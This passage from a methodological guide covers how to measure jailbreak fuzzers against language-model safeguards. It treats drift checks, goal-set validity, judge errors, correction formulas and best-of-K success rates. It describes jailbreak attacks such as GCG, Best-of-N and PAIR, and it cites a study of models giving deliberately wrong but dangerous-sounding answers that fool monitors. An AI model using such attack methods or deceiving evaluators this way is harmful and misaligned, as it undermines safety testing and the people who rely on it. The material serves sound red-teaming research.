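A tester can avoid most of these problems by running an open-weight model on their own computers and keeping a copy of the weights and software, so that anyone can repeat the test years later. But such a model lacks the filters and monitoring of a commercial service, so it is better suited to comparing fuzzers than to judging how safe a deployed product is. Some hosting arrangements also make tests easier to repeat. Abraham and Bucknall found that the hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash, a short code computed from its contents, and keeps old versions available. A tester who records the hash can later confirm that the deployment is identical.

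For a closed service, the tester can check for drift by choosing a set of control prompts before the campaign and sending each one several times at the start, at intervals, and at the end. A permutation test can then show whether the replies changed between two dates. It pools the replies from both dates, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split produces a difference at least as large as the real one. If this rarely happens, chance is a poor explanation for the difference, and the tester should report the results from before and after the change separately.

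Such checks can be cheap. Chauvin and colleagues estimated that hourly monitoring with their method would cost $0.14 per endpoint per year, compared with $146 and $332 for two earlier methods. However, their method needs word probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) demonstrates, on 131 endpoints, a method that needs only the words of the reply. It searches for prompts to which the model's two most likely answers are nearly tied, because even a small change to the model will alter how often each appears.

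The reply to a harmless control prompt, such as the letter "x", won't change if the provider tightens a filter that reacts only to dangerous content. A campaign against safeguards therefore also needs controls that the safeguards react to, preferably including some requests that the target refuses only part of the time. These partly refused requests need many repetitions. If the target refuses a request half the time, the refusal rate observed over 20 tries has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, which would hide a small change in the safeguards.

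### Refusals, blocks and errors

A fuzzer may fail to get a harmful reply for several reasons. If an input filter blocks the prompt, the model never receives it, so the attempt reveals nothing about the model's training. If an output filter blocks the reply, the model had probably started to comply despite its training. A tester who logs both as refusals cannot tell how the model would behave on a host with weaker filters, or which safeguard the developer needs to repair.

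Some services return a recognisable block message or error code, so the log should keep the complete response, including any codes. If the source is unclear, the log should mark it as unknown.

Technical errors need a category of their own. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a study of language models as hacking agents, the software logged 91 apparent refusals by Claude that all turned out to be messages that Anthropic's servers were overloaded. Other researchers merge the categories deliberately. One of the judges in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts provider blocks and API errors as refusals. If 100 attempts produce 40 harmful replies, 40 refusals and 20 overload errors, the success rate is 40% when the errors count as refusals and 50% when the tester excludes them.

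Rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer may send in a given period, cause many such errors. They also slow a campaign down, which matters if the fuzzer has a time limit. The tester should retry failed requests and report whether the retries counted towards the query budget.

An account ban does more damage, because it ends the campaign at a point that depends on what the fuzzer has sent. If the fuzzer was working through its goals in order, the later ones remain untested, and counting them as failed attacks makes the model look safer than the evidence shows. But a ban is also a safeguard that ordinary attackers face, so the tester should report the number of queries sent before the ban separately from the success rate.

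A provider's terms of service can prevent a fuzzing campaign. Six of the nine providers in *Silent Updates* had terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way. Monteuuis and colleagues left commercial models out of their jailbreak tests because of such restrictions. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest. A tester who gets the provider's permission should also ask whether the account will be exempt from misuse monitoring, since the tested system would then differ from the one ordinary customers use.

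### Requests that are really harmful

A test of safeguards also depends on the goals it uses. Content validity is the degree to which the items in a test represent what the test is meant to measure. For a jailbreak test, this means that complying with a goal must be something the model's safeguards should prevent.

Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts that Junjie Chu and colleagues had written for a large comparison of jailbreaks, with ten prompts for each of 16 categories drawn from the usage policies of major AI companies. Without any jailbreak, the prompts succeeded 31% of the time on the most resistant model and 52% on the least resistant. In some categories the rate reached 80–94%. Many of the prompts turned out to be innocuous. One in the adult-content category asked how the subscription model of adult websites works. The high success rates therefore don't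 necessarily mean that the models were very unsafe.

The reanalysis compared each of the ten prompts about political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with one would clearly have broken the policy. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. Many asked whether the model could do something the policy prohibits, without supplying the details it would need. Llama 3 asked for more information in three cases and refused the one prompt that was a clear violation.

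Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political campaigning. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading, because most of the successes may not have broken the ban. Their classification involves judgement, as the seven borderline cases show, and it covers only one category in detail. But even if all seven borderline prompts counted as violations, Chu and colleagues' result would be doubtful, because two of the ten prompts would still not measure violations of the ban.

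Benchmarks measure some kinds of harm more consistently than others. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) ran the prompts from five benchmarks on 13 open-weight models and scored every reply with all five benchmarks' judges. If two benchmarks measure the same kind of harm, they should rank the models similarly on it. They did so for concrete harms such as fraud, but not for privacy, political campaigning or hate. The judges' scores were most consistent on prompt sets whose developers had selected requests with specific, checkable answers or tasks that a model could complete in a single text. They were least consistent on a set produced by a filter that selected for toxic language.

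### Building the goal set

Expert review is the most direct way to find bad goals. For each request, a subject specialist needs to decide whether a full answer would break a written policy and whether it would give real help to someone trying to cause harm. If two specialists review the requests independently, their disagreements can show where the policy is vague, and the tester can then rewrite the disputed requests or report them separately.

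The tester should also send every goal to the target unmodified, as a baseline for measuring how much the attack adds. Maple and colleagues define the resilience gap as the share of safe replies without an attack minus the share under attack. A tester needs to report the baseline along with the gap, because a model that already answers most harmful requests can only have a small gap.

The baseline must also get as many attempts as the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 replies from Llama 2 7B Chat to each of the 160 unmodified prompts at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original comparison had scored 88%, though with a different judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sampled 100 replies to each unchanged request at a temperature of 0.8. They measured a success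 rate of 100% with keyword matching and 50% with a language model as the judge.

Reviewers should remove a goal if its answers are harmless, regardless of how the target responds. Dropping every goal that the target answers when asked plainly would force the baseline to zero and hide real failures, since a model might answer a dangerous request without any attack. It would also produce a different goal set for each target.

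The choice of goals can change a success rate as much as the choice of attack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* breaks down the JailbreakBench results by the source of the goals. An automated attack called PAIR succeeded against the open-weight model Vicuna on 58% of the goals written for the benchmark and on 83% of those taken from AdvBench. Similarly, a model with a higher attack success rate for fraud than for weapons is not necessarily weaker on fraud, because the fraud requests may be milder.

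Duplicates give some requests extra weight. A fuzzer that solves one version will probably solve the others, so 100 goals with many near-copies contain less information than 100 distinct ones. When Larsen combined AdvBench and HarmBench, he removed any request whose text was at least 90% similar to an earlier one, which left 491 requests from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench. A text comparison misses duplicates that are worded differently, so a person still needs to read the list.

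Public goals can also leak into training data. If a developer trains a new version of a model on the requests in a benchmark, the model may learn to refuse those requests and little else. Chouldechova and colleagues use a similar case to show that repeating an identical test does not guarantee a fair comparison between versions. Keeping some items private reduces this risk. The MLCommons general safety benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts per language, divided into a public practice set and a private test set. But outsiders cannot check the content validity of private items, so independent reviewers need access to them. The items also become less private with use, because every test of a hosted model sends them to the provider.

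### Harmless requests as a control

A model that refuses everything would pass any test made up only of harmful goals, so a benchmark also needs harmless requests to measure over-refusal, the refusal of requests that the model should answer. JailbreakBench, for example, measures refusals on both harmful and clearly benign prompts (*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, 2025).

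The choice of harmless requests strongly affects the measured refusal rate. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite earlier work in which one model's refusal rate ranged from 13% to 58% across over-refusal benchmarks. Models rarely refuse questions about cooking but might refuse one about storing household chemicals safely. The most informative controls resemble the harmful goals in subject and wording but have answers that reviewers agree are safe.

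Testers should send these controls both in plain form and with the same modifications the fuzzer applies to harmful goals. The comparison can help explain cases like those in the MLCommons benchmark, where some models gave fewer unsafe replies once the requests were rewritten. If the target answers a harmless request in plain form but refuses it inside the attack template, it is probably reacting to the template. If it replies with nonsense, it may not have understood the modified prompt. Neither result would show that the model can recognise a disguised harmful request.

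## Deciding whether an attempt succeeded

A success rate is the share of attempts that a judge marks as successful, and researchers have not agreed on how to judge success. In *JailbreakEval*, Ran, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed about 90 jailbreak papers released between May 2023 and April 2024. They sorted the judges into four kinds: keyword rules, trained classifiers, language models with written instructions, and people.

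The judges also apply different definitions of success. Some check only whether the model refused, others whether the reply contains harmful text, and others whether it would help someone carry out the request. Detailed but wrong instructions count as a success under the first definition, probably under the second, but not under the third.

### Four kinds of judge

A keyword rule searches the reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts a success if it finds none. It takes almost no compute and always gives the same result on the same text. Ran and colleagues found that it was the second most common method, with 23.1% of uses, partly because researchers wanted numbers comparable with those of well-known earlier attacks. But no list covers every way of refusing, and one published list left out "not legal" and "not ethical". A keyword rule also counts gibberish as a success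 and a reply that apologises and then complies as a failure.

A trained classifier, such as the RoBERTa model in GPTFuzzer, learns from labelled examples. It is fast, and its verdicts stay the same as long as its weights do. It is less reliable on text unlike its training examples, such as replies from a newer model. Commercial moderation services are also classifiers, but they are designed to detect offensive or dangerous content in general. They can miss a harmful answer in neutral language, and they don't check whether the text answers the request.

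A language model given a rubric (a written set of scoring rules) can read the goal and the whole reply together, so it can recognise a refusal followed by compliance. However, it may count an empty answer as a success because the tone is eager, or miss a harmful answer because it includes a safety disclaimer. It may also refuse to process harmful material, which leaves gaps in the data.

Researchers check the other three against human experts, who are slow and expensive and disagree with one another. For the MLCommons benchmark, nine reviewers labelled the same 40 replies. Maple and colleagues report a reliability of 0.88 for the final verdict, but only 0.54 for whether the reply legitimised the harm and 0.63 for whether it enabled the harm, the two components of that verdict. A single reviewer then labelled the other 819 replies. Reviewers without specialist training may also be unable to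 tell whether a convincing technical answer is correct.

### Compliant but useless answers

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed a rubric that measures how useful an answer is. A language model decides whether the target refused, then rates the answer from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. The ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and

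score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness has rescaled ratings of 0.75 and 0.25, so it scores 0.5.

To test the rubric, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 replies and treated the median rating as correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, a keyword rule overestimated harmfulness by 0.48 on average, and the rubric by 0.01. Across 17 jailbreaks, the keyword rule's ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to rank jailbreaks higher when people ranked them lower. The rubric's ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the human ranking.

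One reason for the difference is that jailbreaks can make a model less capable. Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals in other models tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's score on 171 harmless exam questions. A judge that checks only for refusal does not measure this loss in quality.

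Some models also give wrong answers that look like successful jailbreaks. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* describes models that respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but are subtly wrong and therefore harmless. These answers fooled every output-based monitor in the study. Simple classifiers could detect them from the model's internal activity, which a black-box tester can't see. The tester therefore needs someone who can check the facts in the answer.

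### Guidelines for each request

A general rubric leaves the judge to work out what a useful answer to each request would contain. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), published at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026, lists this content in advance for each request. Its authors had surveyed 37 jailbreak studies, chosen for being highly cited or published at leading conferences, and found that most judged success by keywords or by using a language model with general instructions.

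One benchmark has 200 harmful requests, most of them rewritten from six older collections. Each request comes with a checklist of the specific things and steps that a useful answer must mention, with an average of 4.3 points per checklist. Six safety experts reviewed the checklists. The judge only has to check which points appear in the reply, and the score is the share it finds.

Huang and colleagues tested ten attacks, some of which had reported success rates above 90% in earlier studies. The best attack scored about 30% under the guidelines. GPTFuzzer scored 37% on GPT-4 Turbo but only 3% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where Yu and colleagues had reported at least 87%.

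Stricter judging is only part of the explanation, because the new benchmark also used different requests and a different measure. A score of 30% on the new benchmark could mean that the target answered 30% of the requests completely, or that it gave 30% of the necessary content every time. An older benchmark with a yes-or-no judge might give 30% in the first case and 100% in the second.

A separate test compared the judges on replies that appeared to be failed attacks. The table shows the percentage of these replies that each judge counted as successes:

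| Judge | Agrees, then refuses | General advice | Restates the request | Gibberish | Misunderstands the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal keywords | 8 | 36 | 88 | 74 | 73 |
| Agreement keywords | 85 | 62 | 34 | 45 | 66 |
| HarmBench classifier | 31 | 13 | 64 | 36 | 22 |
| PAIR's rating prompt | 17 | 10 | 17 | 15 | 12 |
| StrongREJECT | 22 | 25 | 17 | 11 | 39 |
| GuidedBench guidelines | 6 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 7 |

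These figures are approximate error rates, because a language model sorted the replies into the five types and a few replies did contain some harmful information. As a further check, two experts labelled 700 replies. They agreed with each other on 93% of the replies, and the main judge model agreed with one expert on 97% and the other on 95%. The method's main drawback is the work of writing and reviewing a checklist for every new request.

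### How reliable are language-model judges?

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six published judges on two sets of human-labelled replies. Five of the judges need a general language model, and Mu used the same one for all five so that differences would come from the method. On 400 replies, some of them refusals, JADES was 92.3% accurate, StrongREJECT 89.5% and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%. JADES, which splits each request into weighted sub-questions, wrongly counted 5.8% of the failed attempts as successes.

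The other set had 330 replies, none of them outright refusals, and people had labelled 73 as successes. The judge from JailbreakBench was 85.5% accurate on this set, but labelling every reply a failure would have been 78% accurate. The judge's precision, the share of its claimed successes that were real, was only 64.7%. These figures imply that it found 55 of the 73 successes and added 30 false ones. It would report a success rate of 26%, fairly close to the true 22%, because the false successes partly offset the missed ones. A judge can therefore estimate the success rate fairly well while misjudging many replies.

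Mu notes that each set came from researchers who had also designed one of the six judges. JADES was the most accurate on both sets, including the one its developers did not collect.

Even small changes to a judge's instructions can change the measured rate of harmful replies. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of a judging prompt that all defined harm in the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to judge the same replies from six models to 400 HarmBench requests. DeepSeek V3's rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Changing only the wording, while keeping the structure and style of instruction the same, moved its rate by up to 20.1 percentage points.

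Most of this sensitivity came from copyright, where the wording moved the rate by 39.6 points. In every other category, including chemical and biological weapons, the range was at most 5.4 points. The models with the highest and lowest rates kept their ranks under nearly all versions, but several in the middle changed order. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment shows how much the results differ between prompts but not which prompt is right.

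The style of a reply also affects a judge's verdict. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tested four open safety judges on 300 labelled examples and then changed how the replies were written. Zhang reports that these changes raised a judge's miss rate on harmful replies by up to 24 percentage points. Giving a judge a precise policy can also fail to control its verdicts. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when the definition of safety differed from the one they had learned.

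### From judge error to a wrong success rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Let a be the true success rate. A fraction a of attempts succeed, and the judge counts TPR of them. The remaining 1 − a fail, and the judge counts FPR of those. Therefore

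expected measured rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two targets that are equally easy to break. The judge is 80% accurate on both, yet it reports different success rates. Given the true rate, the accuracy and the measured rates, the judge must have the following error rates:

| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
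| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected measured rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

For target A, the measured rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. For target B, it is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60. B looks 14 points easier to break only because the judge is more lenient with B's replies. A fair comparison therefore requires more than using the same judge for both targets or knowing the judge's overall accuracy.

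Judges do make more errors on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Timm and colleagues found that their judges' error rates differed by model and domain. The attack can also affect the error rate, since an attack that confuses the target may produce nonsense that a judge mistakes for compliance.

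*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge overestimates the true rate when it is below FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR) and underestimates it when it is above. This threshold is 40% for target A's error rates and 75% for target B's.

False positives matter most for robust targets, where nearly all attempts fail. If a developer halves the true success rate of attacks on a model from 2% to 1%, a judge with a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05 will show a drop only from 6.7% to about 5.9%. Most of the attempts it still counts as successes are false positives.

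### Correcting the rate

If the tester knows both error rates, rearranging the equation gives the true rate:

a = (measured − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 for target A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 for target B. Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The correction becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close, because it divides by the difference between them. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, a one-point error in the measured rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. If the two are equal, the judge's verdicts contain no information about the true rate and the formula is undefined. The corrected rate can also be negative, for example when the estimated FPR is 5% and the measured rate is 3%. In that case, either the estimate doesn't apply to this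 campaign or chance has produced an unusually low count.

The tester has to estimate TPR and FPR from human labels, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues use this approximation for the variance of the corrected rate:

variance = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + a² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)²

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of replies in the test, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of human-labelled failures and successes. For target A, with 400 replies and 100 labels of each kind, the 95% confidence interval extends about 12 percentage points either side of the corrected rate. Even with unlimited replies it would extend about 9 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the labels. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then adding more of whichever kind of label narrows the interval more.

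Reusing a judge's error rates from one model to correct the scores of others can make a comparison less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) demonstrates this with biology exam questions that have known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded the true difference.

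This happened because the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The difference between TPR and FPR was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Estimating the rates separately removed the confident error, but the new interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. Fiedler had better results with an estimator that starts from the average human label and uses the judge only to refine it. This estimator correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points, three times the real gap.

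### Fuzzers exploit the judge's errors

A fuzzer makes judge error worse because it mutates the prompts that the judge accepts. Suppose a fuzzer tries 1,000 candidates on one goal, each with a 1% chance of drawing a harmful answer, and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05. On average, the judge will accept 9 real successes and about 50 failures, so about 85% of the new seeds will be failures. Their mutants may inherit the features that caused the false positives, such as a format that makes the target agree to help but give no useful content. The FPR can then rise during the campaign, and an estimate made beforehand on ordinary replies will be too low.

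*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a similar case from outside security testing. A judge gave higher scores to explanations that contained certain keywords. A program that rewrote prompts to raise those scores ended up making the model wrap every explanation in meaningless boilerplate full of the keywords, and the scores rose.

False successes also accumulate over repeated attempts, even if the fuzzer learns nothing from earlier ones. If the judge wrongly accepts 2% of failed replies and its errors are independent, 50 attempts at a goal that the target never answers have a 64% chance of producing at least one false success. A fuzzer that stops at the first reply the judge accepts would then record the goal as solved.

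*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined these effects with 6,642 human-labelled replies from five attacks on four open-weight models. One attack, Best-of-N, sends many randomly altered versions of a request and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of the attacks before correction for false positives and the lowest after. For attacks that refined prompts step by step, human ratings of harmfulness did not rise consistently as the search went on.

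*A Coin Flip for Safety* also found that four safety judges performed close to chance. On replies to unmodified requests, in a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy was as low as 45% for one target and 58% for another. Mu measured 88.3% for the same classifier. Much of the gap comes from the samples, because the study labelled only replies that a version of StrongREJECT had already marked as harmful. This removed the easy refusals and kept the harmless replies that StrongREJECT had misjudged. The low figures therefore don't describe a judge's accuracy on all replies, but they are relevant to fuzzing, where a judge also selects which prompts to keep.

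The tester should therefore use one judge to steer the search and another to score the result. Among the fuzzers compared earlier, *Papillon* did this. By contrast, *REPRO* (2026) describes a search tool that stopped when its judge accepted a candidate and then used the same judge to report a 100% success rate. The paper lists this as a threat to validity and leaves open what share of the successes were false. The scoring judge should also assess fresh replies to the final prompts, because the steering judge may have accepted a logged reply by mistake.

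A second judge helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Chouldechova and colleagues reran an attack that samples many replies and keeps the one a scoring model rates highest. When they let the final judge choose the reply instead, the success rate rose only modestly. But the scoring model and the judge had the same kind of training, so they probably shared many errors. Panels of judges can share errors too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong.

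Human labels are the only direct check on such shared errors, and they need to cover replies from every combination of tool and target. A small, convenient sample can mislead. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, developers tuned a judge until it agreed with human labels on 80% of a 15-item subset, but it agreed on 51.9% of the full set of 54. The tester should draw the sample at random from the final replies and hide from the labellers which tool and target produced each reply.

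The sample must include replies that the judge rejected as well as those it accepted. It then gives an estimate that doesn't require dividing by TPR − FPR:

a ≈ measured × (share of accepted replies that are real successes) + (1 − measured) × (share of rejected replies that are real successes)

Suppose the scoring judge accepts 300 of 1,000 replies. People label 100 of the accepted replies and find 60 real successes, then label 100 of the rejected ones and find 4. The estimated success rate is 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.04 = 0.208, or about 21%, compared with 30% according to the judge. With this many labels, the estimate for the 1,000 replies is accurate to within about 4 percentage points. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used only the first term of this sum, because its labellers saw no rejected replies. Here, that would give 18% and miss about 28 successes that the judge rejected.

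## Success rates, query budgets and cost

A success rate has a clear meaning only when the tester states what the rate estimates and how much effort the attacker was allowed. Two testers could judge every reply perfectly and still publish rates that are barely comparable, because one may have made a single attempt at each goal and the other several hundred.

### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues explain the problem with a comparison to medicine. Suppose 65% of the patients who take a new drug in a trial are alive after three years, compared with 40% of those on the standard treatment. Doctors want to know what will happen to future patients, so they use the trial's percentages to estimate survival rates in a wider population. Those unknown population rates are the estimands. In a jailbreak test, the estimand is the probability that an attack achieves its goal, and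 it depends on three things:

- **Success criteria:** the rule that a perfect judge would apply to each reply.
- **Goal distribution:** the population of harmful requests that the test goals represent.
- **Conditions:** what the attacker knows, can change and can spend.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing success rates. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the estimands must be comparable. Comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another would fail this requirement, however many patients took part. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate must be a sound estimate of its estimand. Biased judges and harmless test goals both violate it.

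Meeting both requirements is not enough if success is poorly defined. A tester could count every reply containing the word "hibiscus" as a success, and do so with perfect accuracy on every model, but the resulting success rate would have nothing to do with safety. A larger sample would not help, because it reduces only random error.

The goal distribution matters most when a tester compares kinds of harm, because the goals for one kind may be milder than those for another. The comparison is sound if both sets of goals are random samples of what users ask a deployed system. The two success rates then show which kind of request the system handles worse in practice.

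### One attempt and many

The number of attempts is the condition that changes success rates most easily. Let p be the chance that one attempt at a goal succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K. Therefore

best-of-K success rate = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Even a small p can produce a high success rate when K is large:

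| Chance per attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 50 | Best of 392 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This formula applies to a single goal. For a set of goals, the tester has to calculate the best-of-K rate for each goal and then average the rates. Putting the average one-shot rate into the formula instead can give a very wrong answer.

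Suppose two targets both have a one-shot success rate of 0.2. Target A always gives harmful help on a fifth of the goals and never on the rest. Target B gives harmful help a fifth of the time on every goal. With ten attempts per goal, the success rate is still 0.20 for A but rises to 0.89 for B. Any target with an average one-shot rate of 0.2 must have a best-of-10 rate between these two values.

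More attempts can therefore reverse a ranking. If a developer lowered B's one-shot rate to 0.15 on every goal, B would look safer than A in a test with one attempt per goal, but its best-of-10 rate would be 0.80, four times A's.

The same effect explains why raising Llama 2's temperature increased its best-of-49 rate even where the average one-shot rate barely changed.

Testers can avoid this ambiguity by publishing the number of attempts and successes for each goal. Suppose a log contains n independent replies to a goal, of which c are successes. If a reader picks K of the replies at random, the chance of including at least one success is

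1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. With 50 replies and 3 successes, the estimated best-of-10 rate is 0.50. A reader could use this formula to compare a study that made 50 attempts per goal with one that made 392. It does not work for an adaptive search, in which each attempt depends on earlier replies.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which attackers adapt over several turns of conversation. For a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, so the pass rate is one minus the attackers' best-of-n success rate. The test excludes the classifiers that surround the model in the deployed product.

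For indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, OpenAI instead gives an average per query. The share of these attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If every attack had an independent 0.21% chance of working, 1,000 attempts would still have an 88% chance of producing at least one success. That chance would be much lower if a few attacks nearly always worked and the rest never did.

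### Several meanings of "Top-1"

Fuzzers add another complication because they try many prompts as well as many replies. The resulting success rates can measure any of these quantities:

| Counting rule | What the rate measures |
|---|---|
| One-shot | Share of goals on which a single reply succeeds |
| Best of K replies | Share of goals on which at least one of K replies to the same prompt succeeds |
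| Best of several prompts | Share of goals on which at least one prompt succeeds, possibly a different one for each goal |
| Best template, same goals | Success rate of the best template on the goals used to find it |
| Best template, new goals | Success rate of a chosen template on goals that played no part in the search |

In the GPTFuzzer paper, "Top-1" means the success rate of the single best template, but in Junjie Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 jailbreaks, it means that at least one attempt succeeded on a goal. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and that the accompanying code often omits the calculation. Readers can rarely correct a mismatch in definitions unless the researchers kept detailed logs.

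Choosing the best template and scoring it on the same goals also inflates its measured success rate. Imagine 1,000 templates that would each succeed on exactly half of all possible goals. If a tester tries them on the same 100 goals, their scores will vary by chance, and the best will probably succeed on about 66. On new goals, its expected success rate is still 50%. Measuring how well a template generalises therefore requires a separate set of goals.

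### Comparing 392 attempts with one

Chouldechova and colleagues show how these differences affected a published comparison of two attacks. Generation Exploitation, developed by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks words. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses a model's weights to find a string of characters that makes compliance more likely. On Llama 2 13B Chat, Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that their method was more effective.

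Generation Exploitation had many more chances to succeed than GCG. For each goal, it collected eight replies under each of 49 settings, or 392 in total. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and a separate judge decided whether it was a success. GCG refined its string over 500 steps but produced only one reply for judging, using the final string.

The figure of 0.89 is therefore close to a best-of-392 rate, while 0.31 is a one-shot rate. An attack with a 0.56% chance of success per reply on every goal would also reach 0.89 in 392 independent attempts. Comparing these two rates doesn't show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would try 392 of the 500 strings GCG produced along the way and count a goal as solved if any of them worked.

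### Resampling as a baseline

If repetition alone can produce a high success rate, a new attack needs to beat plain resampling (sending the unmodified request repeatedly). Chu and colleagues gave their jailbreaks about 50 attempts per goal but the unmodified requests only one.

In the test by Chouldechova and colleagues described earlier, 50 plain attempts per request gave a success rate of 83% on Llama 2 7B Chat, whereas most of the jailbreaks had scored below 60% on the same requests. The judges differed and many of the requests were mild, but the result still casts doubt on any claim that a jailbreak works if the only control was a single plain attempt.

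A resampling baseline should use the same target, goals, judge and total number of queries as the attack, including any queries a fuzzer used on failed templates. The baseline matters most when the budget is large. If a fuzzer solves 90% of goals with 500 queries each, a process with a 0.46% chance of success per query on every goal would do just as well. If the tester can adjust the temperature, the baseline should include a setting that produces varied replies.

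Chouldechova and colleagues also suggest Best-of-N, which alters prompts at random, as a stronger baseline. Comparing a fuzzer with Best-of-N shows whether its method of choosing seeds and mutations improves on random variation.

Real attackers retry after a refusal because they may need only one harmful answer, so a one-shot success rate can make a target look much safer than it is. This is a good reason to report best-of-K rates, but every attack under comparison should then get the same number of attempts. If Generation Exploitation gets 392, GCG should get 392 as well.

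The right value of K also depends on the attacker. Someone with a single account may be banned after a few dozen suspicious requests, while someone with many accounts may get thousands of attempts. Retrying helps only if the attacker can recognise a good answer. A best-of-392 rate counts a success even when only one of the 392 responses is correct, but the attacker still has to pick that response out from 391 refusals and wrong answers. A novice may not be able to do this when the wrong answers are convincing.

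*State of Jailbreaks*, by Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes universal jailbreaks as a way to carry out harmful processes that need many interactions with a model. If a process has ten steps and each query has an independent 0.2 chance of success, the attacker will need about 50 queries on average. If the chance is 0.9, the attacker will need about 11. Both jailbreaks would score close to 100% in a best-of-50 test, so a tester should also report the one-shot success rate.

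### Units of effort

The usual measure of effort is the number of queries, which an outsider can count exactly. But queries range from a short question to a long conversation, and a query to a small model costs far less than one to a large reasoning model. Counting tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write, captures some of this difference. Providers charge by the token, usually more for output than for input.

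A fuzzer's reported cost is incomplete unless it includes calls to models other than the target, because two fuzzers with the same query budget can differ greatly in cost. A fuzzer that replaces words with synonyms needs almost no extra computation, whereas one that has a language model rewrite every prompt makes at least one extra call per candidate, and the judge may add another.

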